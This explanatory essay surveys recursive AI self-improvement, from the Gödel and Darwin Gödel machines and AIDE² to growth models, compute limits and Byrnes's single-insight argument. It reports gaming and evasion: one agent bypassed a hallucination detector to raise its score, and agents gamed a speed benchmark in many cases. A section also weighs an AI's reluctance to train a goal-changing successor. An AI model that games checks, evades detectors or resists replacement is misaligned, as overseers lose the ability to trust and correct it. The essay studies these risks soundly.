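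But a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber points out that any given set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable, and that other statements have proofs too long to find in the time available. The problem is worse in practice. People discovered the transformer's advantage in learning from human text at large scale by training models, and no one has proved it even now, so a Gödel machine would probably have passed over the largest architectural insight of the past decade.

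### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems replaced proof with testing. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), a single agent both writes software and edits its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added an archive that keeps every working version of the agent. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit software, even if it scores worse than its parent.

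The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents' new abilities included editing single lines, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors performed worse than their parents, so a rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded them.

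All of this happened in the harness, while the models stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications and took the SWE-bench tests, and OpenAI's o3-mini took the Polyglot tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining a model to future work because of the cost and complexity. The rules for choosing parents were also fixed. The evolved harness did help other models on SWE-bench. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original harness. With o3-mini, the gain was only from 23 to 33 per cent. A successor could therefore inherit a harness with almost no extra work, but how much it gained would depend on how well the harness suited it.

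In a separate experiment, the same system tried to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes made up results for tests it had never run. The researchers scored agents on how rarely a detector found this fault in their records. The system found real remedies, but one agent raised its score by bypassing the detector instead. A person reading the code spotted the trick, but in a loop that ran for weeks without people, later versions would have built on it.

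### AIDE²

Weco, a start-up, released AIDE² in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash works on tasks such as training a model to a target or improving another agent's harness. In the outer loop, a second agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the inner agent's code. Each version gets the same budget for each task, so it can't win by using more resources. The inner agent sees only a public score, while a private score on hidden data determines whether the new version is kept.

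The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals, of which the system accepted seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The system accepted only two changes in a second run and four in a third. The researchers then tested the agents on tasks that had not been used in the selection.

| Test | Starting agent | Best after 47 proposals | Best after 85 proposals | Weco's human-built agent |
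|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests, rating | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning competitions, average percentile | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Weather forecasting, gain in skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Research code, average improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The gains clearly carried over to new tasks. Outside the programming contests, though, nearly all of them had appeared by proposal 47. On research code, the final agent's lead over the human-built one is well within the margin of error, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task.

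Much of the improvement came from organising the search better. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put the entire search history into each prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies and reads a short summary of the history, which makes its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the test. It can therefore try more ideas for the same money. These changes make research more efficient, but an experienced engineer would already be familiar with all of them.

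Srikanth and colleagues also measured cheating on a kind of task the loop had never used. Agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether the speedup survived when the program ran inside a full training job. The starting agent gamed the measurement in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the final agent in 32 per cent and the human-built agent in 39 per cent. The result is encouraging because nobody had selected for honesty, but the final agent cheated in only three fewer cases than the human-built one.

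One accepted change repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system fixed the flaw and didn't exploit it. But an agent that can repair its own scoring script could presumably also change it in its favour, and the hidden score was the main protection against that.

### Better at tasks or better at improving

Hanson's loop needs a system to get better at improving itself, but a system can get better at its tasks for a long time without doing so. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, defines the *improver* as whatever proposes, tests and selects the changes. The improver stayed the same throughout AIDE²'s main run, so the seven accepted versions are evidence of better research agents, not of a better improver. An index that OpenAI published in July 2026 likewise measures how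 well a model does AI research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 per cent, but Huxiu warns against reading the higher score as progress towards completing the loop.

To test the second kind of gain, researchers start two improvers from the same system, give them equal budgets and compare what each produces. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did something close to this by repeating their experiment with the original agent making all the changes. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that this version scored 39 per cent on SWE-bench, against 50 per cent when the agents making the changes could also evolve. On these figures, 19 of the 30 points gained came from search by an unchanging improver and 11 from letting the improver improve. Those 11 points are a meaningful share, but two-week runs are too expensive to repeat often enough to rule out luck.

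Weco's version is the ignition test. The researchers took the best agent from the first half of the main run and had it improve its own code in three runs of 50 steps each. In three other runs, the human-built agent did the same job from the same starting point. Final scores averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps and the human-built one in about 40, which may mean the evolved agent was faster, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Weco claims only that self-improvement now yields more than human engineering, not that the improved agent is a better improver.

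The most favourable result comes from another 2026 system, MetaRSI-v1, which can update its data, harness and model. Liu, Feng and colleagues report that, in the second round, a version with an updated improver gained 7.2 points while one with the old improver gained 4.9. After five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The updated improver was better in that setting, but the gain per round shrank in both versions, and the comparison doesn't count the resources used for the update.

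An agent's ordinary score is also a poor guide to how well it can improve agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same family as the Darwin Gödel Machine, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Its developers found that this can differ from the agent's own present score, which weakens the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent that writes better software is also better at rewriting itself. Hyperagents, another system from 2026, measures the ability to improve agents directly by freezing an improver, letting it produce a fixed number of new versions of a standard agent, and recording how much the best version gains.

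*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026) concludes that some systems have improved how they produce improvements, in limited settings, but that nobody has demonstrated reliable acceleration. Huxiu finds no adequate public evidence that any system has improved how it produces improvements. The results from MetaRSI-v1 and the Darwin Gödel Machine support the paper's conclusion over Huxiu's. However, neither system had to invent a new architecture, and Huxiu notes that most agents still don't change the central algorithm on AI4AI-Bench, a test of how well agents improve learning algorithms. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes agents that rewrite their own underlying architectures as a later phase of its plans.

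Part of the difficulty is knowing which changes are improvements. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that agents which rewrite themselves slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The paper's method removes this limit by letting the tests develop along with the agents. The tests could then drift away from what people wanted to measure, so the method needs an outside standard that the agents can't change. Sakana AI also reports self-modifications that passed their benchmarks and then failed in use.

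### Whether an AI would want a successor

An AI that has to train a successor might be reluctant to do so, as Good predicted a selfish machine would be. Good's solution was to let the machine improve itself, which present technology only partly allows. A new harness or set of notes doesn't change the model's weights, so most of whatever goals it has probably survive. But a model trained from scratch gets its goals from its training, and methods for controlling those goals are imperfect, so the AI would face the same alignment problem with its successor that its developers faced with it.

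Suppose the AI has a chance *a* of achieving its goals if it stays as it is, and a successor with the same goals would have a chance *b*. If a successor with different goals is worth nothing to it, and the successor shares its goals with probability *p*, training one makes sense only if

*p* × *b* > *a*

With *a* at 30 per cent and *b* at 90 per cent, *p* would have to be more than a third. An AI that expected rivals to overtake it soon would have a small *a* and might accept a very risky successor, while an AI that was already secure would be much more cautious. If each rebuild has a 90 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goals, they survive ten rebuilds only about 35 per cent of the time. In the one-step version of the scenario, the AI takes this risk at most once.

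The Gödel machine addresses this in principle, because it judges every rewrite by its present goal and so would adopt a new goal only if doing so served the old one. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large neural network. Distillation might help, since a student that copies its teacher's behaviour may also pick up its goals, but the copying covers only the situations in the training data, and the successor could behave differently in others. Zhang, Hu and colleagues worry that if the benchmark leaves out safety, a self-improving loop could amplify small misalignments from one generation to the next, even if the AI doesn't intend it.

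The argument assumes that the AI has lasting goals, plans for them and decides for itself whether to train a successor. The agents in these experiments produced new versions because researchers told them to, and Der Spiegel (2026) reports that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve. Developers could also train an AI not to mind being replaced. A reluctant AI could stop the loop only if it controlled the training. Otherwise, its developers or a rival company could use its insight to build the successor without it.

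## Whether repeated improvements speed up or fade

An AI that can find architectural insights and rebuild itself around them could still end up improving very slowly. The scenario's fourth condition is that each gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next insight.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Each insight triples the speed at which the AI does research, and each new insight takes twice as much work as the last. If the first takes 12 weeks, the next takes 12 × 2/3 = 8 weeks, and the ones after that take 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 weeks. Since every interval is two-thirds as long as the one before, the whole endless series has a finite total:

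12 + 8 + 5.3 + 3.6 + … = 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 weeks

In theory, the AI finds infinitely many insights within 36 weeks. But if each insight takes 3.5 times as much work as the last, the intervals between insights lengthen from 12 weeks to 14 and then 16.3, and progress fades. The threshold is a factor of three, where the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed and every insight takes 12 weeks.

In practice, each round also has a minimum length, because someone has to build and test the new system. If no round can take less than four weeks, the rounds shorten until there is one insight every four weeks. Research speed then triples with each round, which is exponential growth.

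| | Work doubles each time | Work grows 3.5-fold each time | Work doubles, but no round takes under 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in weeks | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4 … | 12, 14, 16.3, 19.1 … | 12, 8, 5.3, 4, 4 … |
| Insights in the first year | No limit | 3 | 9 |
| Research speed after a year | No limit | 27 times the start | About 20,000 times the start |

The minimum removes the infinity, but growth is still extremely fast. Even the fading series makes research 27 times as fast in its first year. The accelerating series always lasts three times as long as its first round. Hanson's AI takes a few weeks, so with these multipliers it would need to find and use its first insight in about one week.

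### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2013 Yudkowsky described the central question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment," meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of *k* new neutrons, and the reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

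The neutron count grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of other atoms. If they had all come immediately with the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So two processes with the same return per round can differ more than a thousandfold in speed. Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium doesn't try to work around obstacles and an AI might.

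He sketched what different returns would mean for AI. With *k* well below one, exponentially more work brings only steady gains, and millions of copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one. With *k* slightly above one, AIs gradually take over a larger share of the world's research and the economy grows faster. He roughly attributed this view to Hanson. With *k* far above one and short rounds, an AI rewrites its software or acquires more hardware and improves enormously before anyone can build a new chip factory.

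The historical evidence Yudkowsky collected is mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in its rating. But Intel's chips improved exponentially, and faster than the company's research spending grew. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. He concluded that no single law of growth covers all these cases and that people should model the causes behind each one. This seems right. It is also a reason not to assign a single *k* to a whole AI, because the AI might get high returns from faster code and low returns from new architectures.

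*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a similar idea, with a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research. In its model, improvement becomes self-amplifying when the system crosses a stability boundary, not at a particular level of intelligence. Improvement might therefore speed up in a less capable AI that gets good returns, even though it would fade in a brilliant one that gets poor returns.

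### Growth equations

Most recent models replace separate rounds with continuous growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the standard equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA<sup>r</sup>*

Here *A* is the AI's capability and *t* is time. The constant *k* sets the overall pace and is unrelated to Yudkowsky's *k*. The exponent *r* describes how strongly present capability affects the rate of improvement.

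- If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. At *r* = 0.5, each doubling of capability takes about 41 per cent longer than the last.
- If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and capability reaches infinity at a definite date. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before.

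On a graph, the last kind of growth approaches a vertical line (an asymptote) at that date. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the equation is useful if it fits much of the growth before something else intervenes.

Economists have a theory of what determines *r*. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L<sup>λ</sup>A*<sup>1−β</sup>

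*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate pages from training data, which a developer can do only once. With a fixed number of researchers, *r* equals 1 − β, so progress fades.

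Automation changes this because AI researchers are software. If an improvement halves the computation each researcher needs, the same machines can run twice as many. The number of researchers then grows in proportion to *A*, and *r* becomes 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if adding researchers speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

The acceleration can be gradual at first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case in which λ exceeds β by 0.39. Software must improve roughly 370-fold, or double about 8.5 times, before its growth rate rises tenfold. If the first doubling took a month, all 8.5 doublings would take nearly four months.

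These models often treat better AI as more AI. Ord notes that *A* usually stands for efficiency, so the models describe an explosion in the number of researchers, not in their intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a serious weakness when the question is about architectural insights, which mediocre researchers might never find, however many of them there are.

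### How long each round takes

Ord's most important results concern generation time, the time one full round of improvement takes. In the continuous equation, every tiny gain feeds back at once, whereas a real AI has to finish a round before it can use the result. To reach infinity by a definite date, it would have to complete infinitely many rounds by then. Ord proves that this requires both that the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total and that the gains add up without limit.

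The accelerating series in the worked example meets both conditions. But suppose each round lasts 12 weeks divided by its number, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 weeks. The length of a round shrinks towards zero, but the total time grows without limit. The first hundred rounds take about 62 weeks. Only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date, so capability is always finite, however large the gain in each round.

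Growth can still be faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote. For example, suppose each four-week round increases the AI's capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after 20 weeks. It never becomes infinite, whereas under the continuous version of the same rule it would do so in finite time. Ord regards this kind of growth as the default once a model includes generation time. In the continuous equations, it appears only in a narrow range of cases, such as when the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* log *A*.

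The absence of an asymptote is therefore not reassuring in itself, since a three-millionfold gain in 20 weeks would be enough for almost any purpose. Ord makes a similar point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year without changing the shape of the curve.

The minimum time each round of improvement takes matters more in practice. Ord's examples range from seconds for changing the code around a model, through months for improving its initial training, to decades for replacing the machines that make chips. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon. Ord finds it plausible that progress will accelerate as machines replace people in the process, continue exponentially once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off near some limit.

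Hanson's AI changes its architecture in every round, so the months-long loop applies unless the AI can transfer its knowledge easily. With a minimum of 12 weeks per round, the worked example gives four insights in a year and makes research 81 times as fast. That would transform AI research, but it would take much longer than the few weeks Hanson describes. Rounds could even lengthen over time, since checking each new system may take more resources as systems improve, as Liu, Feng and colleagues warn.

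### Whether today's AI sustains its own progress

Cunningham and colleagues used published data in September 2026 to test whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. Their term "self-sustaining acceleration" means that progress speeds up from its own results while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. They express the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. Acceleration requires that

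return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be growing about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

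Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. The actual gain is probably smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 16 points below Opus 4.8, and there was then no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

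At 9 per cent per point, tripling the speed of research, as in the worked example, takes about a 7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. With a return to research of 1, each further 7-fold gain takes seven times as much work, done at three times the speed. If the first tripling took 12 weeks, the next would take 28 and the one after that 65. On these figures, AI progress would fade quickly without more compute and more people.

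The 9 per cent average is likely too high, because staff probably overestimated how much AI helped them. If AI had only doubled their output, the figure would be about 4 per cent. But an average can hide a rising trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be twice as large and above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months.

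The threshold is just as uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed. It is reasonable to conclude from the data that improvement is not yet self-sustaining, but the evidence is weak. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. In an August 2025 forecasting study they cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute, which combines physical compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent.

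Crossing it might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI gets very good at optimising the low-level code that runs on chips, and that code already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed. The AI can double the speed once, but after that the parts of the process it can't improve limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which is a reason to expect less help with architectures.

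In one experiment, METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each extra 1 per cent of speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they may not be typical.

### Estimates for fully automated research

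In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson start from a later point, when AI can already do all the research, and ask whether software then improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of computers. They also use *r*, but for the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In Jones's notation this is λ/β, so the threshold is again 1. In the worked example, *r* is about 1.6 when the work doubles each time and 0.9 when it grows 3.5-fold.

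Software can still improve a lot in a short time when the return is below 1, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson give an example in which automation first cuts the doubling time of AI software to a month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

They compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers grew, and concluded that the return is probably above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends this analysis to include the initial speed-up from automation and how far software is from its limits. Tadepalli compares these estimates with his own and with others by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

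| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of computing | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

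Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates may also be too high for an AI with fixed hardware, because some past efficiency gains came from larger training runs and better data, and because counting only people as the input leaves out the rapid growth in compute for experiments.

Tadepalli argues that sustained acceleration requires progress both in efficiency and in the range of tasks AI can do, with each giving a return above 1. If AI becomes much cheaper to run but can't do certain research tasks, people will still have to do them, and those tasks will hold back the rest. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no cheaper, a fixed stock of computers must be spread over all of them.

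His baseline return is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability figure is based mainly on the growing length of software tasks that AI can complete. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

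This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate how much present AI adds to research. Tadepalli asks whether progress at recent rates would eventually sustain itself as AI takes over more of the work. Progress might become self-sustaining later even if it isn't now.

Several feedback loops can also together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Cunningham and colleagues take this result from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson and three other economists. Suppose, hypothetically, that a 1 per cent improvement in training methods speeds up further work on training by 0.7 per cent and work on running models cheaply by 0.4 per cent, and that the same holds in reverse. Neither field would accelerate by itself. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is enough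 for both to accelerate.

The same mathematics applies to economic loops, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computers. These loops could matter a great deal over several years, but they do little for an AI that is supposed to win in weeks, because making chips and building data centres takes far longer.

### Whether compute for experiments is a bottleneck

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to run experiments, and it may have no more computers to run them on than before. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

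How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute, and it rises as researchers become better able to make do with fewer tests. As an illustration, suppose thought and compute contribute equally to research at the start. With unlimited thought and fixed compute, a standard production function gives a maximum speed-up of

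2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

for any σ below 1. The limit is 1 when σ is 0, so faster thinking achieves nothing. It is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Disagreements about σ that look small can therefore decide the whole question.

Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it in 2025 from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive, and Tadepalli notes that the estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute would give better evidence but would be expensive. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the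 compute, or both.

Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute would slow progress but don't think it would necessarily stop an explosion. With better algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same machines can run more experiments. An architecture that learned ten times as efficiently would allow ten times as many experiments of a given quality. This fits Hanson's scenario rather well, because a single large insight would relieve the shortage all at once.

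It works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If each new generation of AI needs larger tests, the savings disappear. Architectural insights are especially vulnerable to this, since the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out both experimental and training compute, so his results show whether AI can replace human thought in research but provide little evidence about whether it could do without more machines.

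### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 people, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Sixteen cited technical constraints as a reason for some doubt about explosive growth.

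Compute was the constraint mentioned most often, in 11 interviews, while five people mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was judging which ideas were good. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

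Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar dispute about lumpiness, or whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. But here, many of those who take an intelligence explosion most seriously expect small steps to bring it about, and many of the sceptics think large insights are missing.

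Each group had an explanation for the other's views. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections fail, while academics described a culture where people are rewarded for criticism and remember decades of broken promises. Some participants also noted that believers tend to join the companies, which need to impress investors.

The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view, because only 14 per cent of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, so a participant could expect one and still reject both a vertical asymptote and Hanson's lone winner. The interviews took place before most of the rapid automation of 2026, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

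### Applying smooth models to a few large insights

Eth and Davidson say their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, because ordinary improvements that feed back into research would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Evidence for a smooth explosion of this kind is therefore not evidence for Hanson's scenario. Similarly, low returns on the small improvements of recent years don't show that a large insight would also bring low returns.

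The growth equations also assume that ideas get harder to find but never run out. This may be a fair approximation for a long time when improvements are small, but with large insights, the outcome could depend mostly on how many are left. If only four remained in the accelerating worked example, the AI would find the last of them after about 29 weeks. Its research would then be 81 times as fast as at the start, with no large insights left to speed it up further.

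Chance also matters more when progress depends on a few large insights, because the delays and lucky breaks in a thousand minor discoveries roughly cancel out, while the wait for a single large one can vary widely. Suppose each insight arrives at random and the waits average 12, 8, 5.3 weeks and so on. The expected total is still 36 weeks, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the first insight alone has about a one in seven chance of taking more than 24 weeks. If the AI cannot find one insight and every later one depends on it, the process stops, however good the average return.

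Large insights would also make measurements less useful as a warning. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An elasticity below 1 is some evidence against an explosion, but if progress comes in large jumps, it describes only the current architecture. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would add about 15 points to the Epoch index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If a single idea produced such a gain, an AI could pass through a range of ability before anyone could measure the returns there, and those returns might have been rising for some time.

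## The one-step version: a single very powerful insight

In the one-step version, a team finds one architectural insight so powerful that the AI they build around it is already extremely good at thinking. Diminishing returns are therefore no objection, and the AI doesn't have to be better than human researchers at finding insights. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes this kind of sudden takeoff, in which a single key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into something truly intelligent, with no gradual progress in between.

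In the earlier worked example, each insight triples the speed of research, so six in a row give a 729-fold gain. The drawback of the one-step version is that a single discovery would have to produce a similar gain.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most developed recent case for such a discovery. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes thinks it is more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out random. The brain's whole design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet it let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on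 the African savannah.

Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes points out that if one of these theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a simulation that did everything the cortex does, but existing simulations do far less. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

The main weakness of the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is that it's evidence for a large insight only if the two species' brains work differently. Byrnes's argument avoids this problem because it requires only that brains work differently from present AI. Even a rat might have the missing algorithm, as one commenter on the essay suggested. But a different algorithm isn't necessarily a much better one, and we can't tell from the cortex how much computing power its algorithm would need on a chip.

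Byrnes expects this algorithm to go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. Imitating human text gets language models to existing human knowledge fast, but leaves it unclear how they could go much further. An algorithm like the brain's would have to build up its knowledge by itself, much as deaf children in Nicaragua created their own sign language. He therefore thinks most of the difficulty comes before such an AI does anything impressive. Once it could reach human-level understanding, adding neurons, running it faster and copying it would take it further with little extra research.

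Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of time. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within a week. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast based on language models, puts the research needed for the same gap at millions of person-years. Only the fast end of Byrnes's range matches Hanson's few weeks.

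Byrnes also guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human ability and speed. Since one card might take many months to train it, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. At a typical running speed, ten such chips would perform about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in that time, about 4,000 times fewer than GPT-4's training took. His guess comes from his views about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay.

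Recursive self-improvement plays almost no part in this scenario. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Many people who expect a fast takeoff think the difficulty is high and rising, but that AIs doing AI research will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort would be enough. He argues that by the time an AI can do excellent AI research, it will already have the general competence people are arguing about, and its own improvements will only shorten the last part of the process.

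### Objections to Byrnes

If such a powerful algorithm existed, someone might already have found it, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that late, sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he gives wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025 as examples. Fame and money also don't guarantee a quick answer. He mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

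Byrnes believes that language models will never become superintelligent, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay. If he is wrong, the new algorithm might arrive when superintelligent machines already exist, and its discoverers would gain much less. Language models might also find the algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts this because he expects them to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines and programming libraries. He also isn't sure he would care, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. The question matters more for Hanson's scenario, since several companies would have models capable of the same search.

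In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Knoche (2026) disputes the low estimate of compute. Knoche attributes most of the gap in how much data humans and AI need to unfair comparisons, whereas some people take it as a sign that the brain has a far better algorithm. For example, a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours while self-driving systems train on billions of miles, but the teenager has already spent almost two decades learning to see and move. In a 2018 experiment, players needed less than two minutes to finish a simple video game but more than twenty after the researchers disguised its objects. The brain is also much bigger than any AI model, with about 150 trillion connections compared with perhaps 10 trillion parameters.

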